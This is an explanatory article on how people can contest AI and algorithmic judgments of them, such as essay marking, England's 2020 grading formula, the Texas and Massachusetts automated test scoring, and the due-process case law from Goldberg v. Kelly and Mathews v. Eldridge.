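# Contestability and due process for AI systems that judge people

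## What it means to contest an automated judgment

Schools, employers, lenders and public agencies now use software to judge people. An AI evaluator is software that scores, ranks or classifies people or their work, whether by a fixed formula, a classifier trained on past cases or a language model. Its output often leads to an adverse decision, one that denies, removes or reduces something important to the person, such as a grade, a job, a loan or a benefit. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge such a decision with evidence and have it changed if it is wrong. It is part of the older idea of due process, the procedure a decision-maker owes a person before or after deciding against them. That procedure chiefly consists of notice, a hearing and an impartial decider. Parts of both are now law. For instance, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people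 a right to contest some automated decisions.

### From essay to appeal

Hanna, an invented student, writes a psychology exam by hand and needs a mark of 65 to enter a master's course. Her university scans the script, and a handwriting program turns the scan into text. An AI evaluator turns the text into numbers and computes a mark of 60. The university compares this mark with the required 65 and rejects her by letter. She thinks the essay deserved about 72 and has a few weeks to make her case. She has to deal with both the provider, which built the software, and the deployer, here the university, which uses it to make decisions about people.

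*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a notation that fits Hanna's case. Let y be what the university wants to know: 1 if Hanna is good enough for the course, 0 if she is not. Nobody can observe y directly, so the university measures some features of her work, x, and would like to admit her if p(x), the probability that a student with those features is good enough, exceeds a threshold τ. In practice it has only x̃, the features as its computers recorded them, and p̂, a model's estimate of p, so it admits her if p̂(x̃) > τ. The decision can therefore go wrong because the record x̃ is false, the features are a poor guide to y, p̂ is inaccurate, or someone set τ badly. It can also go wrong because the university should never have applied the rule to Hanna.

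A false record is the easiest fault to prove but often the hardest to notice. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, points out that most answers in England's high-stakes exams are handwritten, so automated marking would first need handwriting recognition. If the software reads "casual" wherever Hanna wrote "causal", the university has marked an essay she did not write, and she has no way of knowing what the software read. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant in the same position, whom a bank refuses because its figure for her debts is out of date. They propose showing people the record and asking whether it is right. If correcting the record changes the result, the deployer has little room to resist, because, as Freiesleben and colleagues observe,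 it can defend the old result only by doubting its own model.

A measure can be poor even when every entry is correct. Huang and Grote give the examples of using health costs to measure health needs, and a school's past results to judge one pupil's ability. Essay marking can have the same problem. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 real psychology assignments from three UK universities, and compared the results with the official human marks. Complex sentences raised the machine marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model scorer for short written answers and found it generally robust to meaningless padding, spelling errors and sophistication of style.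 That scorer was built for one kind of test, whereas Corsi and colleagues prompted general-purpose models. Because systems differ in this way, Hanna would need evidence about the one that marked her essay.

The same UK experiment has the clearest figures on model error. All three models pulled marks towards the middle, so a 10-point gap between two assignments shrank to about 3 points or less. Work that human markers scored below 50 gained 11.6 points on average, and first-class work (70 and above) lost 11.9. We should therefore expect an essay worth 72 to get about 60.

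Running the essay through another model would not help Hanna much either. The three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. Disagreement between models is more useful to her than agreement. Suppose the provider could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 30 would admit her and 70 would reject her. At least 30 of them are wrong, whether or not she should be admitted, so unless the university has a reason to prefer the one it chose, the chance of error in her case is at least 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version and think people should be told this figure. It is only a lower bound, because 100 models that all give marks too close to the middle could unanimously reject her and all be wrong.

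The next thing to contest is the cut-off, τ. Raising it excludes more students who would have coped, and lowering it admits more who will not, so choosing it is an ethical decision even when a statistician makes it. The cut-off can also be wrong because it was set for human marks. If the university chose 65 when people did the marking, a mark of 65 means something different when a machine gives it. In Corsi and colleagues' data, machine marks clustered around 61 and spread far less widely than human marks. Stretching the machine marks to match the human spread does not fix this, because it leaves the students in the same order, and in the experiment it raised the average error. The university would give about the right number of high marks, but some would go to the wrong people.

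Finally, the rule may be sound for most people but not for the person being judged. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a health model flags as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he is in the other 5%. Hanna would be in a similar position if the university had let her answer in note form because of a disability and then used software that rewards flowing paragraphs.

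People contesting an automated judgment need to bring in facts that the software never considered. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about government AI, argues that when the legal test for benefits is medical necessity, the factors in the software must not become the only way to prove it. For a student whom a professor suspects of cheating, such facts might be early drafts or a document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal predictor more evidence does not increase its mistakes on average, which is a good argument for admitting the drafts. But no deployer has a model that can process whatever a student brings, so a person has to weigh it.

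Hanna can challenge these faults only if the letter helps her find them. "Your mark was 60 and the requirement was 65" does not help, because it is consistent with any of them. This is why the workshop treated notice as a precondition of any challenge. The appeal also needs rules before anyone can use it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists what someone must settle in advance: what people can contest, who may contest it, who answers for the decision, and what type of review they get. Huang and Grote add the amount of proof, and they separate the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn the result. A page of misread words ought to be enough for a review, but to overturn the rejection, Hanna would have to show that a correct reading raises her mark to 65.

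### Explaining, supervising, auditing and contesting

Universities and companies often answer a demand for contestability with an explanation instead. Hanna needs to know how or why the system produced the 60, but that does not settle whether the university followed its own rules. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argues that methods that expose a system's internal logic do not reveal whether a decision complied with the applicable regulations, and that someone still has to check the decision against those regulations. Some explanations even discourage her from challenging the mark. "You would have passed with a longer discussion section" is advice for next time, based on the assumption that the mark was right.

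Supervision means that staff watch the system or check its output as it runs. They do so on the university's behalf, whether or not anyone complains, and Hanna has no part in it. Checkers also miss errors. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of work with a wrong mark attached, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 22% further from the right mark if they believed an AI had given it than if they believed a colleague had. When it was too generous, the label made no difference. Supervision of that kind would tend to miss marks that are too harsh, which students have reason to complain about.

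In an audit, experts test the system over many decisions. Huang and Grote put the burden of proof here on the developers and deployers, who must show that the model is reliable across everyone it judges. In a contest, the burden falls on one layperson disputing one result. A system with a known percentage of errors may pass its audit even though Hanna's mark is one of them, or fail it even though her 60 was fair.

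Contesting is the only one of the four that the affected person starts and that can end with a different result for her. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) draw on a systematic literature review to define contestability as a property of an AI system that lets affected people "actively challenge, scrutinize, and influence" its immediate outcomes or its future decision-making. They write that this adds "agency and action rather than mere understanding" to explanation. A person needs an explanation to know what to challenge, but the explanation alone gives her no way to challenge it. They also distinguish systems whose workings can be inspected, where designers can build in ways to challenge decisions, from opaque ones, where people must rely on outside mechanisms such as audits and appeals.

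The definition may be too broad because it counts influence over future decisions. A university that fixed its software after Hanna's complaint but left her 60 in place could claim to meet it. The formal version is even weaker, requiring only that for each person there is some input on which some challenge succeeds. Moreira and colleagues partly make up for this with an overall score that includes the success rate of whichever group succeeds least often. But a success rate is hard to interpret, because it also rises when the original decisions get worse. Huang and Grote prefer a narrower definition: information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. This definition focuses on the individual result, but it doesn't cover whether anyone has to act on the demand.

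### When there is no agreed right answer

Whether the software misread a word is a question of fact that anyone can settle by comparing the scan with the text. Whether the essay deserved 60 or 72 is a matter of judgment, and Williamson says that where marking involves subjectivity there may be a range of legitimate marks. An exam board can declare the senior examiner's mark definitive, but a marker who gives a different one has not necessarily made an error. Markers can disagree widely. In the earlier studies of university marking that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between two human markers ran from 0.47 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An outside opinion does not settle such a disagreement. *7 in 10 teachers oppose CSAT essay questions over grading disputes* (Jung, 2026) reports that a parent in South Korea demanded full marks for an English answer, citing an email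 from an American professor. Such an email is some evidence that a higher mark was defensible, but it does not make the lower one a mistake.

Judgments of risk have a different problem. If a bank refuses a loan because it predicts that the applicant won't repay, the applicant can't prove it wrong by repaying. Judgments of trustworthiness are even harder to test, because no single event would settle them even if the bank made the loan.

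A challenger can still dispute the standard itself, for example by arguing that psychology essays should earn no marks for elegant prose, or that schools should not punish the use of AI in exams. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such arguments aside and hold deployers to the principles they already profess, because most disputes are negotiated out of court and a university can hardly reject its own marking criteria. This is a good tactic for Hanna, but it doesn't help a student whose real complaint is that the criteria are bad.

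Hanna can also accept the criteria and dispute how they were applied, using the evidence about squeezed marks and complex sentences. In England she would soon be blocked, because the ombudsman for student complaints cannot consider matters of academic judgment. It can consider the facts and whether the process was fair. Wonkhe concludes that "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. If no academic judged the essay, Hanna can complain about the process without proving that the essay was worth 72. If she won, she would probably get the essay properly marked, with no guarantee of a higher mark.

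### Formulas, classifiers and language models

How much Hanna can find out depends on what kind of AI evaluator the university used. The simplest is a formula. People write down the rule, such as one mark for "oxygen" and none for anything else, or they add up a few measured quantities with fixed weights. Given the formula and her own data, she or an expert helping her can redo the calculation and find any errors. But she can't learn from the calculation whether essay length, for instance, deserved any weight.

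A trained classifier learns its rule from past cases. The Texas Education Agency built the scoring engine for its state tests from thousands of answers that people had already scored, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Some classifiers are simple enough for an expert to read like a formula. With a deep neural network, Williamson notes, the builders can still specify all of the training data, and the same answer always gets the same mark. So Hanna could ask how often the system errs on essays like hers, or have it mark a corrected transcript. But even its designers cannot readily say which features of her essay led to her mark of 60. The system may also have learned the prejudices of the people who marked the training essays, in which case close agreement with human marks does not answer a complaint of bias.

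A language model is a general-purpose text generator that receives the essay along with written instructions, called the prompt. Unlike the other two, it can give reasons in plain English, but these are easy to overrate. Williamson warns that the steps such a system reports do not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. If the stated reason is that Hanna left out the control group, but the control group is on page two, she has good grounds for a review. Even a reason that fits her essay perfectly does not prove that the mark was based on it.

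Repeating the test is of limited use to Hanna. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 86.7% to 99.4% of them, depending on the model, so a rerun would reproduce most of the errors. The prompt mattered more for some models than for others. Across 27 versions of the prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, and supplying the university's full marking criteria made it less accurate. Hanna therefore learns little from an assurance that the software "applied the criteria" unless she can also find out which model marked her essay and with what prompt.

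## How algorithmic grading led to disputes

Hanna wrote the essay that the software marked, but in August 2020 students in England received about 718,000 A-level grades, which decide most university places, for exams that nobody had sat. The government had cancelled the exams because of Covid-19 and directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual wrote a formula to do this, published it, checked it for bias and set up appeals, but it still withdrew the results four days after students received them.

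### England's formula

For every subject, Ofqual asked each school to judge what grade each student would probably have achieved and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. The grades were implausibly high. Teachers would have given an A*, the top grade, to 13.9% of entries, up from 7.7% the year before, and a B or better to 65%, up from 51.1%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each student would perform on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so accepting the grades would have given an advantage to students with optimistic teachers. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and, for most classes, replaced the grades.

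The formula appears in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, its technical report on that summer's results. For each school, subject and grade, it gives P, the predicted share of the class with that grade or better:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who achieved that grade or better in the subject in recent years. The other terms adjust C if this year's class is stronger or weaker than earlier ones. To measure the difference, Ofqual sorted students across the country into ten bands by their results at GCSE, the exams that English students take at 16, and counted how many in each band later got each A-level grade. In its illustration, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, compared with 9.2% in the second band and 0.5% in the fifth. Applying these national rates to this year's class gives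 q, and applying them to the school's earlier classes gives p. Ofqual couldn't match every student to their GCSE results, so r is the proportion it could match in this year's class or in the earlier ones, whichever is lower. The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p), so a class with no matched results gets the same spread of grades as earlier classes.

Suppose that 20% of a school's past students got an A*. National rates predict 30% for this year's class and 25% for the earlier ones, and r is 0.8. Then P = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × (20% + 30% − 25%) = 24%, which is six students in a class of 25. The exam board works down the teacher's ranking and gives the first six students an A*. The seventh gets an A, however good her work was and even if her teacher had submitted an A* for her too.

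A later step could still have given her the A*. Ofqual placed all students on a national scale with 100 marks to a grade, then moved the grade boundaries until the national totals came out as intended. If the formula gave her school 50% at A or better, the seventh student would get a notional mark of about 592, just under the starting A* boundary of 600. She would get her A* if the boundary fell by eight marks, but that depended on national figures she could not influence.

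Strong students at weak schools had a bigger problem. Imagine a class of 25 at a school where nobody has recently got an A*. The class resembles earlier ones, except that one student has GCSE results in the top band instead of the fifth. She raises q by (36.1 − 0.5) ÷ 25, or about 1.4 percentage points. Even if r is 1, the formula predicts A*s for 1.4% of the class. That is about a third of a student, which rounds down to none, so she won't get an A* even if her teacher ranks her first.

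The bottom of the ranking worked the same way. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past students had failed to earn any grade. The formula predicts that 3.1% of this year's 35 students will fail, which rounds to one student. The student whom the teacher ranked last therefore fails, even if the teacher expected her to pass.

Ofqual could defend the overall accuracy of its results. When it tested the method on 2019 data, the calculated grades were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. The chance of an exact match was similar to the chance that an ordinary examiner awards the same grade as a senior examiner. Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social or ethnic group. But the accuracy test assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, and a student can lose a university place over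 an error of one grade. Students who doubted their grades in 2020 also had no exam scripts for somebody else to check.

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It took the harmonic mean of the number of entries that year and the number of past entries, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the formula, and in between it combined the two. A class of six with 18 past entries has a harmonic mean of 9, so the teachers' grades would count for 60% and the formula for 40%.

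Private schools gained most from this exception because they teach many small classes. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, while the share at sixth-form and further education colleges rose by 0.3 points. Ofqual could have kept the national total down by grading larger classes more severely, but it decided not to penalise their students for other teachers' generosity. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor told MPs that the regulator knew about the advantage to private schools but could not find a way to remove it. He still preferred the formula because it reduced those schools' relative advantage overall.

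In total, exam boards lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, nearly all of them by one grade. They raised 2.2%.

### Appeals and withdrawal

Students could not appeal, but their schools could do so for them. According to Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020), a school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong grade or rank by mistake, or if the exam board had used the wrong data. It could also argue that its past results were a poor guide to 2020's, for instance because a boys' school had started to admit girls, a flood had disrupted one year's exams, or an unusually able student did not fit the school's history. Whittaker reports in *Exams 2020*, written for the education newspaper FE Week, that Ofqual left this to schools because in most cases only someone with data on the whole school could see the problem.

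Nobody could appeal against a teacher's grade or ranking. Ofqual argued that no one was better placed than teachers to make these judgments, and that moving one student up the ranking would move others down. The formula set how many of each grade a class received, so if a class had six A*s, the student in seventh place could only get one by taking it from somebody else, who would then need an appeal of her own. Schools also could not appeal on the grounds that they disagreed with the formula, according to guidance for students that the MP Caroline Ansell posted on her website.

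A student who suspected prejudice had to allege malpractice, which Ofqual treated separately from an appeal. She needed to show "something specific or something surprising" that her school could not explain. Ofqual gave the example of a student from an ethnic minority who learns on social media that most of her minority classmates also got lower grades than they expected. The exam board might then check the class ranking for evidence of bias, but the student had no right to see the full ranking herself. Ofqual's *Letter to students* (2020) told students not to ask for their grades or ranks while schools were submitting them, and after results day they could ask only for their own.

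According to Taylor, Ofqual estimated that about 0.2% of grades would be anomalous because they belonged to bright students at schools with a history of low attainment. It could not tell in advance which of these grades to change, so it relied on appeals to find them. For A levels, 0.2% would be around 1,400 grades. But a student with a lowered grade could not know whether hers was one of the 1,400 or one of the other 280,000 lowered grades, and every such student had a higher grade from a teacher who knew her work. The appeals process was meant for rare exceptions and was much too small for the number of students with a plausible complaint.

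The government backed down on 17 August, when the education secretary said in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. The same day, Taylor confirmed in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. This helped students whose grades the formula had lowered, but not those whose teachers had underrated them. Ofqual still refused appeals against teachers' judgments and allowed appeals only for administrative mistakes, such as confusing two students with similar names.

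Taylor later told MPs that "the fundamental mistake was to believe this [system] would ever be acceptable", as BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports. He doubted that a better algorithm would have helped, because people won't trust a process in which they cannot affect their own result by showing what they can do. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods and also withdrew their results, which is some evidence for his view. However, Taylor's account makes the failure sound like one of public opinion. The stronger objection is that the top student at the school with no A*s was given the wrong grade, and Ofqual had known that some grades like hers would be wrong.

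### The International Baccalaureate in Norway

Students of the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school diploma that universities in many countries accept, also missed their exams in 2020. The organisation that runs it based grades on coursework, teachers' predictions, and what it called "school context" and "historical data". Some of the students were in Norway, where the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, took up the case. O'Hare and Amparbeng report in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that Datatilsynet issued a draft decision on 8 August ordering the organisation to award the grades again.

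Datatilsynet treated grades as personal data, which the GDPR requires organisations to process fairly and keep accurate. It found that the IB had done neither, according to the data protection newsletter Privacy Kit. The newsletter contrasts this with England, where Ofqual argued that the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions did not apply because people had been involved. Datatilsynet did not need to settle how much of the decision was automatic, because the fairness and accuracy requirements apply to any processing of personal data.

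These principles also reach further than Ofqual's appeals, which let an English school ask whether the exam board had put the right numbers into the formula. A data protection authority can ask whether the resulting grade is fair and accurate for the individual student. A grade that depends on other students' results at the same school may be a good forecast for the class but wrong for that student. The IB could reply that a forecast isn't inaccurate merely because it is uncertain, and that every exam mark is an estimate. This is a reasonable defence of predicting a grade from a student's own coursework, but a much weaker defence of predicting it from other students' results.

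The argument did not get a full hearing that summer. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reported that Datatilsynet had given the IB until 21 August to respond. By 17 August the IB had reviewed its results and announced an adjustment in which no student would receive a lower grade than before. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, noted that the UK's data protection regulator had apparently said nothing about what the Norwegian decision meant for IB students in Britain. The draft is therefore evidence that a regulator was willing to apply these principles to grades, but it isn't a settled precedent.

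### Texas and the rescored tests

Software that marks a student's own work avoids the main complaint of 2020, because a better answer can earn a better score. Disputes are instead about whether the software judged the answer properly. Texas has had many of these since it began scoring written answers in its state STAAR tests, which children take from about age eight, with an automated engine. Some educators learned of the change late. The state's education agency had mentioned automated scoring to legislators in August 2022, but it announced the switch at a conference in autumn 2023 and published the details that December. The Texas Tribune (2024) quotes the head of the school administrators' association, who thought there should have been some consensus about whether it was fair.

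The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the agency trains and tests its scoring engine. Before a question counts towards anyone's result, the agency tries it out on students, and people score their answers. The engine learns to imitate those scores. TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI* puts the training set at 3,000 answers. The agency then tests the engine on answers it has not processed before. To pass, the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another and give each score about as often as they do.

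In the live test, the engine first scores every answer written in English, while people score all the answers written in Spanish. The engine also estimates how likely its score is to match a person's. If the estimate is low, often because the answer falls between two scores, the answer goes to a human scorer. Answers that are very short, mostly copied from the test or full of words that did not appear in the training set also go to a human scorer. At least a quarter of all answers go to people, and a human score always replaces the engine's. With this system, Texas needed fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before.

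The system's weak point is answers that the engine confidently misjudges, because they are not sent to a person unless they happen to be in the agency's monitoring sample. Up to three quarters of answers never reach a human scorer. The agency's standard for accepting the engine is also lower when human scorers are less consistent. If two people disagree about a fifth of the answers to a question, an engine that disagrees with people about a fifth of them will pass.

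Parents who doubt a score can ask the school district to request a rescore by a person. The fee is $50, which the agency waives if the score changes. Dallas's school district requested thousands of rescores, and about a third of the scores rose, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Of roughly 450 third-grade tests, 85% received higher scores.

The district chose which tests to send for rescoring, so these figures are not error rates for the engine. Suppose the engine scored 2,000 out of 100,000 tests too low, an error rate of 2%. If teachers spotted half of these and sent them for rescoring, along with 2,000 tests that turned out to be fine, a third of the rescored tests would get higher scores. The fee also gives districts good reason to pick tests that look wrong, since a district that sends 3,000 tests and sees 1,000 scores change pays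 $100,000 for the other 2,000.

Some scores would rise on rescoring even if the engine were as good as a person. Markers differ, so every score contains some luck. A district that picks surprisingly low scores is picking unlucky ones, and a second reading by anyone will tend to be higher. To separate this effect from a fault in the engine, Texas would need people to rescore a similar set of tests that people had originally scored. The selection also hides scores that were too high, because no district asks for a rescore of those.

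The Dallas figures give a minimum number of scores that a human reader would raise. An 85% rise is also hard to attribute to luck alone and would justify a closer look at the third-grade questions. But a Texas appeals court ruled against district leaders in a dispute with the state that partly concerned the many essays that scored zero. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that written answers "do not lend themselves to precise scores", and was not persuaded by the share that rose. The court gave more weight to the state's experts, who had defended automated scoring in detail. Brister is right that a changed score does not prove the first one was a mistake. But if the scores are so imprecise, there is also little reason to prefer the engine's score to the human one.

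Estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample. Texas drew one for its spring 2024 tests, and the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that every question in the sample met the agency's criteria. The engine did poorly on answers it scored with low confidence, which is reassuring because people rescore those. The sample is better evidence about the average student than anything from Dallas, although the agency was checking its own system. A random sample can still miss a fault that affects very few answers.

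### The Lowell teacher and the 1,400 essays

Massachusetts had a fault of this kind in 2025. Software scores essays on the state's MCAS tests. In grades three to five, an essay can earn up to seven points, four for the development of ideas and three for correct English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. Each summer the state sends school districts preliminary results and gives them time to report apparent errors before the results become final.

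In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell compared her students' essays with their scores and thought some of the scores were wrong. She told her principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two, differences that markers could reasonably argue about. The software had given the third essay zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

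After the district's report reached the state, Cognia, the company that runs the scoring, investigated. It found the fault in about 1,400 essays across 145 districts, out of some 750,000, according to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of local news coverage. Cognia rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others. The state attributed the errors to a technical issue and said it had resolved the matter by early August.

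The fault affected fewer than 1 essay in 500, so someone who reread 100 essays at random would have had about a 17% chance of finding an affected one. The teacher noticed it because she knew how her students wrote, and a zero for a competent writer stood out. Complaints like hers are good at finding faults that a random sample could easily miss, but a random sample is better for measuring how common those faults are. A state that uses software to score essays needs both.

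The procedure also helped. The teacher could see both the essay and its score, whereas English students in 2020 had no work to check against their grades. She also had time to object before the results became final. Most importantly, the company treated three odd scores as a possible sign of a wider fault. If it had corrected only the Lowell essays, nearly 1,400 other students would have kept their wrong scores.

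### Language models and the rules on AI marking

The Texas engine learned from thousands of scored answers to each question. Universities that want to automate marking are more likely to use a general-purpose language model that has not been trained this way on their assignments. The evidence for these models is weaker. In the UK experiment by Corsi and colleagues, the three models agreed with the human markers on the grade band for only 35–65% of assignments, and their marks were sensitive to length and vocabulary. A student who got a lower band than she expected would therefore have a serious argument that another marker would have given her a different one. The disagreement would not show which marker was right, because each human mark in the experiment was also a single judgment.

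Regulators have mostly responded by requiring a person to take part in the marking. Ofqual told exam boards in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, tells teachers the same about coursework they mark. Texas is much more permissive. It requires human scoring for a quarter of the answers and accepts the engine's score for most of the rest. An English exam board that used the Texas system would break Ofqual's rule for every answer that no person had read.

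The English rule makes somebody responsible for each student's mark, and a marker who read the essay would catch a zero given to a good one. It is less clear that the rule improves ordinary marks. A board could comply by showing examiners the machine's mark and asking them to confirm it, and the Greek experiment that Wonkhe describes suggests that teachers correct harsh marks less well when they believe an AI gave them. If examiners marked each essay before seeing the machine's mark, that mark could not influence their judgment, but the board would save much less money.

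### What each student could challenge

The four disputes differ in which part of the decision was open to challenge.

| Case | The data | The rank or mark | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, before the withdrawal | Schools could correct errors | No appeal | Schools could argue that their past results were a poor guide, but not that the formula was wrong |
| England, after the withdrawal | Schools could correct clerical errors | No appeal against the teacher's grade | The formula could no longer lower a grade |
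| IB in Norway | The regulator objected to the use of other students' results | The regulator proposed an order to grade again | The regulator judged the method unfair |
| Texas | Not the usual ground of dispute | A person rescored the answer for a fee | District leaders raised it in court and lost |
| Massachusetts | Districts could report problems before results were final | Districts could report a score that looked wrong | The company looked for the same fault in other essays |

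English students had the narrowest rights. Even before the withdrawal, a student whose school had a typical history could challenge little more than the arithmetic, which was usually correct. Students in Texas could get a new judgment of their work, which is what most people want from an appeal, but this did not change the scoring engine. Students in all of these cases needed a school, a district or a regulator to act for them at some point in the official process, and those with an attentive teacher had a much better chance than those without.

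The systems also differed in whether a successful challenge would hurt other students. England's formula fixed the number of top grades in each class, so one student's successful challenge would have lowered another's grade, and Ofqual used this as a reason to refuse appeals about rank. Texas and Massachusetts score each answer against a written standard, so no other child's score had to fall when the Lowell essay went from zero to six.

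## What administrative law demands of a fair decision

In the grading disputes, people could mostly challenge only what the exam authorities chose to leave open. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, limits that choice. Judges developed most of its rules in disputes over human officials' decisions about welfare payments, licences and public jobs. More recently, they have had to apply the same rules to scores that software produces.

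### A hearing before the money stops

The leading American case on the timing of a hearing is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had stopped, or was about to stop, some residents' welfare payments. One resident, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. After the residents sued, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and persuade a supervisor that payments should stop. The city then sent the recipient a letter with its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and to send a written statement. If the official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could have a full hearing only afterwards.

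The Court held that this was not enough. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the city had not disputed that this covered welfare. The city therefore had to give recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. It had to give them notice of its reasons, let them speak to the person deciding and question opposing witnesses, and allow them to bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial, which ruled out anyone who had helped make the original decision, and had to give reasons based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing. A letter from the recipient was no substitute, because many recipients could not write well and a letter-writer cannot tell which points the official doubts.

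The Court did not require a full trial, or a hearing before every loss of a government benefit. Welfare was special because a person wrongly cut off might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed to be ineligible, many of whom could never repay the money. He also thought the majority was weighing interests by its own sense of fairness, so nobody could predict how the Court would decide the next case.

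The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the next important case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had been drawing disability benefits for anxiety and back strain. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it believed he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, and his benefits stopped. He could still have a hearing, but people in his position waited more than a year for the result.

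The Court weighed three factors to decide whether he should have had the hearing first, and American courts still use this test. The first is how much the decision matters to the person. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, together with the probable value of any additional safeguard. Courts weigh these two against the third, the government's interest, which includes the cost of the safeguard.

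Eldridge lost on all three. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that most recipients had something else to live on. It reasoned that doctors' reports can be assessed well in writing, that Eldridge's representative could read his whole file and respond before the decision, and that hearings for everyone who asked would be expensive. Justice William Brennan dissented, saying the Court was speculating about hardship. He noted that the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

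### The test with numbers

Suppose a state agency uses an AI evaluator to review a benefit of $500 a month. The software ends 10,000 people's payments each year, and 8% of these decisions, or 800, are wrong. Before stopping anyone's payments, the agency could send them the data the software used and invite corrections. If this costs $10 a person and exposes a quarter of the errors, the agency spends $100,000 to prevent 200 wrongful cuts, which is $500 each.

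The agency could also offer a hearing before payments stop. Suppose 2,000 people ask for one, each hearing costs $500, and 300 people win. The hearings cost $1 million. The 1,700 people who lose have each drawn another two months of benefit while they waited, which adds $1.7 million that the agency will probably never recover. The total is $2.7 million, or $9,000 for each wrongful cut prevented.

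Whether that is too much depends on what a wrongful cut does to someone. A person who wins a later appeal gets the missing payments back, so the harm comes from going without them in the meantime. For someone with savings, that harm might amount to $1,000 in late fees, interest and worry, which justifies the letter but not the hearing. For someone who gets evicted, it could easily exceed $9,000. This calculation supports the result in *Goldberg* for the very poor and the result in *Mathews* for people with other resources.

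Under this calculation, a more accurate evaluator weakens the case for a safeguard, even though the people it still misjudges suffer just as much as before. If only 2% of the decisions are wrong, the letter catches 50 errors instead of 200, and the cost of preventing each one rises from $500 to $2,000. The Court accepted this consequence, saying that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedure. That approach disadvantages people like the vegan with thalassaemia, whom the software misjudges because he is unusual.

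Judges do not do these sums, partly because they seldom have the figures. The parties in *Mathews* put forward reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same benefits programme. The highest figure covered only people who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. The rate across all denials was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding mistakes that the agency corrected at the reconsideration stage, usually within about two months. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling. Claimants could add new medical evidence at any time, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

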